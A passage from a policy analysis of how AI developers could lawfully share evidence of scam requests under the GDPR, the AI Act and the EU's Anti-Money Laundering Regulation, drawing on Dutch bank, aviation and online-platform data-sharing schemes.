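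### Notice, objections and mistakes

People have a right to know who receives their data. A general notice that the developer exchanges evidence of fraud with named competitors would meet much of this duty without revealing to the ring that it had been caught. A competitor that receives personal data normally has to inform the people concerned within a month. It doesn't have to if informing them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing, but it must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. This exception would cover the ring, but it is harder to justify for the 300 intended victims, since the developers have their phone numbers and a warning might save some of them money.

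People can also object to a use of their data that is based on legitimate interest. The developer would have compelling grounds to refuse an objection from the parcel ring, but not one from the novelist once somebody had read her conversation.

The Digital Omnibus could upset this balance because, on Cornelißen's reading, it would extend the right to object to every use of personal data for AI. The Council of the EU's June draft lists an "unconditional right to object" among the safeguards that count in a company's favour. This is a good safeguard for ordinary users whose messages train a chatbot, but if it became compulsory for fraud detectors too, the ring could demand that the developers remove its messages from the training data. The final law should make an exception for confirmed misuse.

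The strongest reason to be careful about sharing account details is that a developer may flag honest users by mistake. Suppose the Dublin developer has a million users, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It flags 900 fraudsters and 999 honest users, so more than half of the people on its list are honest. If it sent the list to both competitors and they closed every matching account, up to 999 honest people could lose all three services because of one company's error.

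The GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing access to a chatbot could be serious for a translator who depends on it for work, though it may not be for everyone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the Dublin developer could be responsible for an automated decision if its competitors closed accounts just because it had flagged them.

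Each competitor should therefore treat a flag as a reason to check its own records, and close an account only if a person finds evidence there. The Dublin developer also has to tell the recipients when it corrects or deletes a record, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If every flag expired after, say, six months, corrections that never arrive would do less damage.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

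A fraud detector can also treat whole groups unfairly. If many of the scams in its training data mention Nigeria, it may flag honest users of Nigerian origin more often than other honest users. Testing for this may require data on ethnic origin, which Article 9 protects.

The AI Act has an exception for work to find and correct bias. It used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, and a detector of scam requests is probably not one. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, extended it to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models. The new Article 4a applies if the work is strictly necessary and the bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. National Law Review reported that in January the EU's data protection authorities had asked for a strict limit of this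 kind.

Under Article 4a(1)(d), the exception still forbids companies to pass the sensitive data to other parties or give them access to it in any other way, and the 2026 amendments apply this condition to everyone the exception now covers. On a strict reading, even an outside auditor could not look at the records. A company must also show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, restrict and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

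The three developers could still test the shared detector together by exchanging totals. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 6 of 100 honest users of Nigerian origin at the first developer, 4 of 50 at the second and 8 of 150 at the third. That makes 18 of 300, or 6%. If the total for other honest users is 36 of 1,200, or 3%, the detector wrongly flags honest users of Nigerian origin at twice the rate of others. No developer has seen another's records, and the totals are large enough that they are unlikely to reveal anything about one person.

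The exception would not allow the developers to keep the ethnic data to catch more fraud, because it covers only the detection and correction of bias. Apart from this article and one on officially supervised test schemes, the AI Act leaves the GDPR as it is.

### Does legal doubt prevent useful sharing?

Companies complain that they cannot tell what the law allows. The Frontier Model Forum lists this doubt and the fear of penalties among the reasons companies hold back from sharing data. In its comments on the first draft of the EDPB's guidelines, the insurer AIG objected to an "artificial distinction between fraud prevention and criminal offences". The same message can be evidence of both, so a company may find that one paragraph supports sharing it and another does not. The European Banking Federation asked for examples of how companies may use personal data to train AI that prevents fraud.

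The final guidelines have sections on preventing fraud, network security and reporting to the authorities, but none on training AI or on competitors sharing evidence of misuse. In his commentary *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (2026), the lawyer Etienne Wery finds that the EDPB has softened its position but left some ambiguities.

Company lawyers have good reason to be cautious about sharing safety data. A company can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches of the GDPR, or €400 million on a turnover of €10 billion. If the Dublin developer shares its evidence, much of the benefit goes to its competitors' users. A lawyer who advises against sharing will rarely be blamed for a fraud that another company failed to stop.

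Still, these complaints come from organisations that would gain from looser rules, and they do not show how much sharing the law has prevented. Developers can already exchange descriptions and synthetic examples with hardly any legal risk, so the GDPR is a poor explanation if they are not doing so. Legal doubt probably does the most harm in the case of requests without identifying details, which are useful for training and unlikely to hurt anyone. A cautious lawyer could still object to sharing them because a competitor might recognise who sent them.

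### Is "safety" too broad a purpose?

Privacy groups fear that companies will use the word "safety" to justify almost anything. noyb says the governments' changes to the GDPR would create "massive loopholes for AI". A pool that began with parcel scams could expand to drug use, political extremism and self-harm, and companies could justify each addition as a safety measure. Journalists, doctors and security researchers ask questions that look dangerous out of context. Searching for misuse also means reading private messages. In the first draft of its guidelines, the EDPB warned that some security measures involve extensive analysis of what people write, which counts against the company in the balancing test, as National Law Review explained.

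A report by the EDPB (2026) summarises 33 responses to its draft guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Companies and business associations sent 18 of the responses, and non-governmental organisations sent only five. Respondents welcomed the statement that legitimate interest may cover a platform's voluntary searches for illegal content, while non-governmental organisations asked for clear limits on surveillance technology. The statement supports a developer that looks for fraud on its own service, but it does not settle whether the developer may send what it finds to a competitor.

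The privacy groups' worry is most serious for full conversations and account details, because those records can expose a particular person or be used to punish them. It is less serious for a description of a scam. The rules should therefore be stricter for more detailed records, and the necessity test already supports this.

The three developers could answer much of the criticism by defining their purpose as detecting requests to write payment scams and agreeing that nobody may train a general chatbot on the pool. An independent auditor would have to check that they kept to this, since no developer can see what the others train. The three could also ask a data protection authority to approve a code of conduct covering requests without identifying details, which would reduce the legal doubt for everyone who followed it.

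The developers could start exchanging descriptions and synthetic examples at once, and add reviewed requests after a documented balancing test. If either competitor is in the United States, the Dublin developer would also need a legal way to transfer the requests there. Each developer should keep the full conversations it collected and use them in the joint work only through federated training. The developers should not exchange account details until each has identified a law that permits it.

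## How do banks, airlines and online platforms pool such data?

Five Dutch banks built a shared system for spotting criminals before any law clearly allowed it, and closed it after four years. Their experience is directly relevant to case B, because a money launderer who uses several banks is as hard for each bank to spot as the parcel ring is for each developer. Airlines and online platforms also pool sensitive records, and their schemes are still running.

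### The Dutch banks' pool

Suppose a gang sends €50,000 from a company at one bank to a company at a second bank, then to a company at a third, and then back to the first company. Each bank sees one payment arrive and another leave, which looks like ordinary business. Somebody with all three banks' records would see the money return to the company that first sent it.

ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) to look for patterns that no single bank could see. Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring* reported that they combined a year's transactions in a pilot and planned to replace their five screening models with one. In July 2020 they made TMNL an independent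 private company and became its shareholders. That December, the law firm Ropes & Gray explained in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* that the banks expected an amendment to Dutch law to allow collective monitoring.

In the meantime, TMNL monitored only business customers and said that it replaced identifying details with codes, according to PrivacyWeb's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*. The government's bill would have let banks pool the transactions of all their customers, except private individuals' payments under €100, according to a finance ministry comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*.

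The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told parliament that this would be mass surveillance by a "banking dragnet". It thought the bill fell short of the standards the Court of Justice of the EU had set in cases such as *Digital Rights Ireland*, which struck down a law requiring telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch bills, also recommended dropping joint monitoring, as the MP Derk Jan Eppink reminded the lower house of parliament.

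Almost everyone in such a pool is innocent, which is a good reason not to create it. But the circle of payments is visible only if the pool includes companies that nobody suspects yet. Replacing names with codes makes the pool less intrusive but doesn't remove this conflict.

The Dutch government wanted each EU country to be able to allow wider sharing, but no other government pressed for this. The finance minister told the Tweede Kamer that the European Commission feared financial firms would move to whichever country had the loosest rules. The EU chose a single, narrower rule instead. In July 2024 the banks began to wind down TMNL because they judged its model incompatible with the new regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

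Some campaigners thought TMNL had been unlawful from the start. The foundation Human Rights in Finance commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that the banks had committed a criminal offence by outsourcing their monitoring, as L33tz reports in *Human Rights in Finance Sues Dutch Central Bank Over AML*. The foundation also claimed that the illegal processing affected "more than 10 billion data subjects". That figure exceeds the world's population, so the foundation may have meant payments. No court seems to have ruled on whether TMNL broke the law.

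It is hard to tell how much money laundering TMNL caught, because nobody independent seems to have counted the crimes it uncovered. *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Siegers, 2024) discusses TMNL's impact and lessons, but Siegers worked there.

### The legal gateway in Article 75

A legal gateway is a provision in a statute that expressly permits defined parties to share defined data for a defined purpose. One example is Article 75 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (European Union, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing*, 2024), which replaced the Dutch plan. It covers banks and other businesses that must check their customers for signs of money laundering, and will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the EDPB. Two banks would use it as follows.

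1. They assess the risks to people's privacy and notify their supervisors. The supervisors check the arrangement, where relevant with the data protection authorities, before any sharing begins.
2. They select the customers. They may share data only about those who present a higher risk, those in listed categories such as senior politicians, and those about whom they need more information to judge the risk.
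3. They exchange what is strictly necessary, which may include a customer's identity, transactions and risk analysis. They may share the contents of a suspicious transaction report only if the public body that received the report agrees.
4. They log every exchange. If software produced the information, people must have adequately overseen it.
5. The bank that receives a warning makes its own assessment before it refuses or drops the customer. If it does so, its file has to record that some of the information came from the partnership.
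6. Neither bank passes the information on, except to the authorities and in a few other listed cases.

Supervisors can also make the banks commission an independent audit.

These safeguards are much stronger than anything in the Frontier Model Forum's published terms. But sharing data under Article 75 would not help much to detect the circle of payments, because none of the three companies looks risky to its own bank. The banks could argue that they need more information about all three, but if they argued this about every customer, they would in effect be recreating the Dutch pool. Article 75 therefore helps banks follow up existing suspicions more than it helps them find new ones.

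The EDPB and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority are writing joint guidelines and plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) is still worried about the Dutch bill to implement the wider set of EU rules. According to Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet*, the AP considers the extra data sharing justified only if the measures demonstrably work. The lack of independent results from TMNL makes that hard to show.

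### Airlines and the promise not to punish

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited crews to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant to admit them to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

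A pilot who lands on the wrong runway, for example, can send NASA a report. An analyst may phone the pilot for details. The analyst then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, which serves as a dated receipt, and keeps only an anonymous version. FAA rules forbid using the report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA hears about the landing from somebody else, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years.

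NASA has received well over a million reports and issues safety alerts based on them. The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots did not report what happened. Airlines can partly fill this gap with flight recorder data, which capture what happened whether or not the crew reports it.

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, ASIAS, has combined flight data and staff reports from airlines and other operators since 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data. The US transport department's inspector general wrote in *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013) that MITRE must keep the data confidential and use it only for information sharing that the programme's executive board directs. According to ASIAS, operators sign governance agreements and MITRE holds their data in de-identified form.

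In an early version of the programme, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the airlines kept their data on their own servers and analysts sent queries to them. Suppose that ten airlines each make 200 landings a month at the same airport, and each records two or three warnings that a plane is too close to the ground. Any one airline might put its warnings down to chance. Together they have 25 warnings in 2,000 landings, and if the usual number is five, the approach route is probably the cause. *Safety Data Sharing*, published by NBAA, an association of companies that fly business aircraft, makes the same point about small operators, which often have too little data to understand their own risks.

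Several rules prevent the FAA or an employer from using the data against crews. The FAA has promised to use ASIAS information only for safety, not to punish, according to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*. Its regulations also forbid it to punish an airline or its staff on the basis of data from an approved flight-recorder programme, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Much of what airlines submit voluntarily is also exempt from public records requests under American law. Removing names gives pilots some protection even if somebody breaks the rules.

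By 2019 the members of ASIAS included 47 large airlines and 88 business aircraft operators (NBAA, 2019). Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* credits the programme's data with 19 safety improvements. In *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum gives the programme much of the credit for making American flying safer, but she was writing for MITRE, and accidents were already becoming rarer before 2007. Still, the airlines have kept contributing for almost two decades, which they probably would not have done if the data had regularly been used in disciplinary hearings.

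This is a good model for AI incident data. An engineer who records why a scheduling assistant sent dental reminders to the wrong patients is in much the same position as the pilot on the wrong runway. After the dismissals at OpenAI, such a promise might also reassure staff who deal with outside investigators. The model suits misuse data less well, because the parcel ring acted deliberately and the developers want to close its accounts. In case B, the developers could promise not to punish staff who report a missed scam, but they could not make that promise to the people who wrote it.

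### Fingerprints and signals on online platforms

Online platforms deal with people who intend harm, so their schemes are closer to case B. The oldest kind uses fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. A specialist charity confirms that an image is illegal and calculates its fingerprint, a code that barely changes if somebody resizes or recompresses the image. Platforms compare each upload with a shared list of these fingerprints and act on any match. They never need to send each other the images, which would usually be a crime.

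Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist content in 2016. A match there is less conclusive, because an abuse image is illegal whoever posts it, while a video of an attack can be propaganda in one post and journalism or evidence of a war crime in another. Each company in the scheme decides whether to remove a match, and human rights groups have warned that platforms delete evidence when they rely too heavily on automated removal.

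A fingerprint list can find copies of known images but cannot show that one offender has accounts on several services. The Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched Lantern in 2023 to help platforms detect this. A member that finds evidence of child sexual exploitation can share a "signal", which may be a web address, an image fingerprint, a keyword or an account detail. In one case, signals from Meta led the payments company Block to find 18 accounts with suspected links to the sale or purchase of abuse images.

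The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* reports 31 member companies, three of them financial institutions, and 983,602 signals shared that year. Web addresses and fingerprints made up 96% of the signals. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, contained account information, the kind most likely to harm someone by mistake. Another 32,729 were keywords and prompts for generative AI, so competitors already have a precedent for sharing the text of harmful requests.

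The results are harder to interpret. The 2024 figures below, from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, exclude action by the company that first shared the signal.

| What members acted against | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | About 31,500 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by 69%, although more companies reported results. The Tech Coalition warns that companies have changed how they track outcomes, and reporting is voluntary, so the true totals may be higher. It also acknowledges that account signals have declined and that some signals concern old activity. The figures suggest that Lantern helps catch offenders, but they don't reliably measure how much.

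Lantern rests on a contract between its members, not a special statute, so a European member still has to find its own legal basis. Lantern's rules require each signal to be lawful, necessary, proportionate and consistent with the published privacy policy of the company sharing it. A person checks each signal before the company shares it, and each recipient has to investigate before acting. Lantern does not let members close accounts automatically. Members may not accept signals from governments and must disclose any government request for access within 14 days, according to BSR, a consultancy that the Tech Coalition hired to assess the programme's effects on human rights.

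BSR warned that legal pressure might still lead companies to act on every signal automatically. It suggested exploring outside audits and researcher access, and recommended an advisory board. The Tech Coalition has since commissioned further reviews from BSR, which is useful but not the same as letting an outsider check a random sample of signals.

A person whose account is closed by mistake has to appeal to the company that closed it, and may never learn that another company's signal prompted the investigation. The Tech Coalition does not seem to publish the number of mistaken signals or successful appeals. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. Lantern played no part in this, but sharing the father's details through it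 could have spread the error to other services. Lantern should report corrections as prominently as it reports closures.

Meta also hosts the database on a platform it provides for free. The Tech Coalition controls who gets access, but Meta is a member itself, so it is a less neutral custodian of everyone's signals than MITRE, which is not an airline.

### Permission to test for abuse images

Sometimes the law forbids a safety test. A developer testing whether its image generator can make child abuse images might create one, which is a crime in Britain even if AI produced the image. Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, wrote in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced serious legal risk.

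The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for authorised testers. The government can attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw an authorisation and make it an offence to break the conditions. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

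The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can use the defence until ministers make regulations and authorise testers. The act permits testing but doesn't require it, so a careless developer can avoid learning what tests would show. The BBC reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

This is the closest existing legal route for sharing red-team data. The list of offences includes distributing images, so the regulations could let one authorised tester pass evidence to another in connection with a test. Training is more doubtful, because the act defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create illegal material. A company that trained a detector on the images would need another legal route.

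### What would work in case B?

The three developers want to warn one another about the parcel scam, train a shared detector and find out whether the ring has accounts with all of them. Four proposals would help with these three tasks to different degrees.

| Proposal | Warn the others | Train a detector | Find the ring's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI information-sharing centre | Yes, if it covers fraud | Probably not | Probably not |
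| Neutral trustee | Yes | Yes, on reviewed requests | Only if a law permits it |
| Federated training | No | Yes, including on full conversations | No |
| Legal gateway | Yes | Helpful but probably not essential | Yes, for confirmed cases |

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the information-sharing centre. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it gave the job to the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No opening seems to have been announced since.

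A new centre may not be needed for sharing information about cyberattacks. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that industries already run, though IT-ISAC is one of those centres and a new one would compete with it. CISA (2025) has also published a voluntary procedure for sharing information about AI security incidents.

The legal protection for such sharing is fragile. A 2015 law shields American companies that exchange information on cyber threats, but Congress has been renewing it for months at a time. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported an extension only to 30 September 2026 and called for a long-term one. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new government council for discussing threats lacks its predecessor's liability protections.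 Even if both problems were solved, a centre for threats to AI security might well consider a €2 parcel scam outside its remit. The GDPR would also still apply to the Dublin developer, whatever American law allowed.

A neutral trustee could start sooner. The developers would take requests their staff had confirmed as fraud, remove identifying details and send the requests to the trustee. The trustee would check the labels, train the detector and give it to each developer without sharing the others' records. Under the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement, no member can see what another trains on shared material, and a trustee would largely solve that problem.

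A trustee for AI developers would need more independence than MITRE, which follows the directions of a board. A board of three AI developers could vote to extend the pool from payment scams to political extremism. The trustee should instead have a fiduciary duty, as in a data trust, to the developers' honest users and the scams' intended victims, and should be able to refuse a new purpose even if all three developers want it. It would also need funding, which the FAA provides for ASIAS. Its records would be a target for hackers and subpoenas and, unlike the airlines' reports, would have no special protection from disclosure, so it should delete the requests once it has trained and tested each version.

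Federated training would leave the trustee with less to protect, because the full conversations would stay with the developers and the trustee would only combine their model updates. The developers should copy Lantern's rule that a person checks the evidence first, so that a fraud ring cannot easily plant misleading examples. But the banks could not find the circle of payments by averaging five models, and somebody would likewise have to link records to find the ring's accounts.

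Each developer could send the trustee the account details of confirmed fraudsters, and the trustee would tell the developers only about matches. The trustee would need to limit the length of these lists, because a developer that submitted all 10 million phone numbers with one prefix could learn who used its rivals' services. The developers would still need a law that satisfies Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of data on criminal offences. They could not rely on Article 75 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, because it covers only businesses with anti-money-laundering duties.

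A gateway for AI developers could borrow most of Article 75's safeguards, including the advance check by authorities, the log, the audit and, most importantly, the ban on acting without an independent assessment. In the earlier example, the Dublin developer's detector flagged 999 honest users. If its staff cleared 95% of them, about 50 would remain on the list. If a competitor's staff then reviewed those 50 just as carefully but made different mistakes, they would close only two or three honest accounts. The real number could be higher, because some messages, such as the novelist's convincing scam letter, might fool both teams.

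Such a law should cover only payment fraud that a reviewer has confirmed, and every entry should expire after six months unless somebody confirms it again. It should also give people a single place to appeal, which Article 75 does not. If the novelist won her appeal, the trustee would tell all three developers to correct their records, so she would not have to find out which company made the first mistake.

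The law would take years to pass, and American competitors would still need a lawful way to receive the data. The Dutch banks founded TMNL in 2020, and the legal gateway that came out of the dispute does not open until 2027. The developers should ask for their own gateway before they build anything that depends on it.
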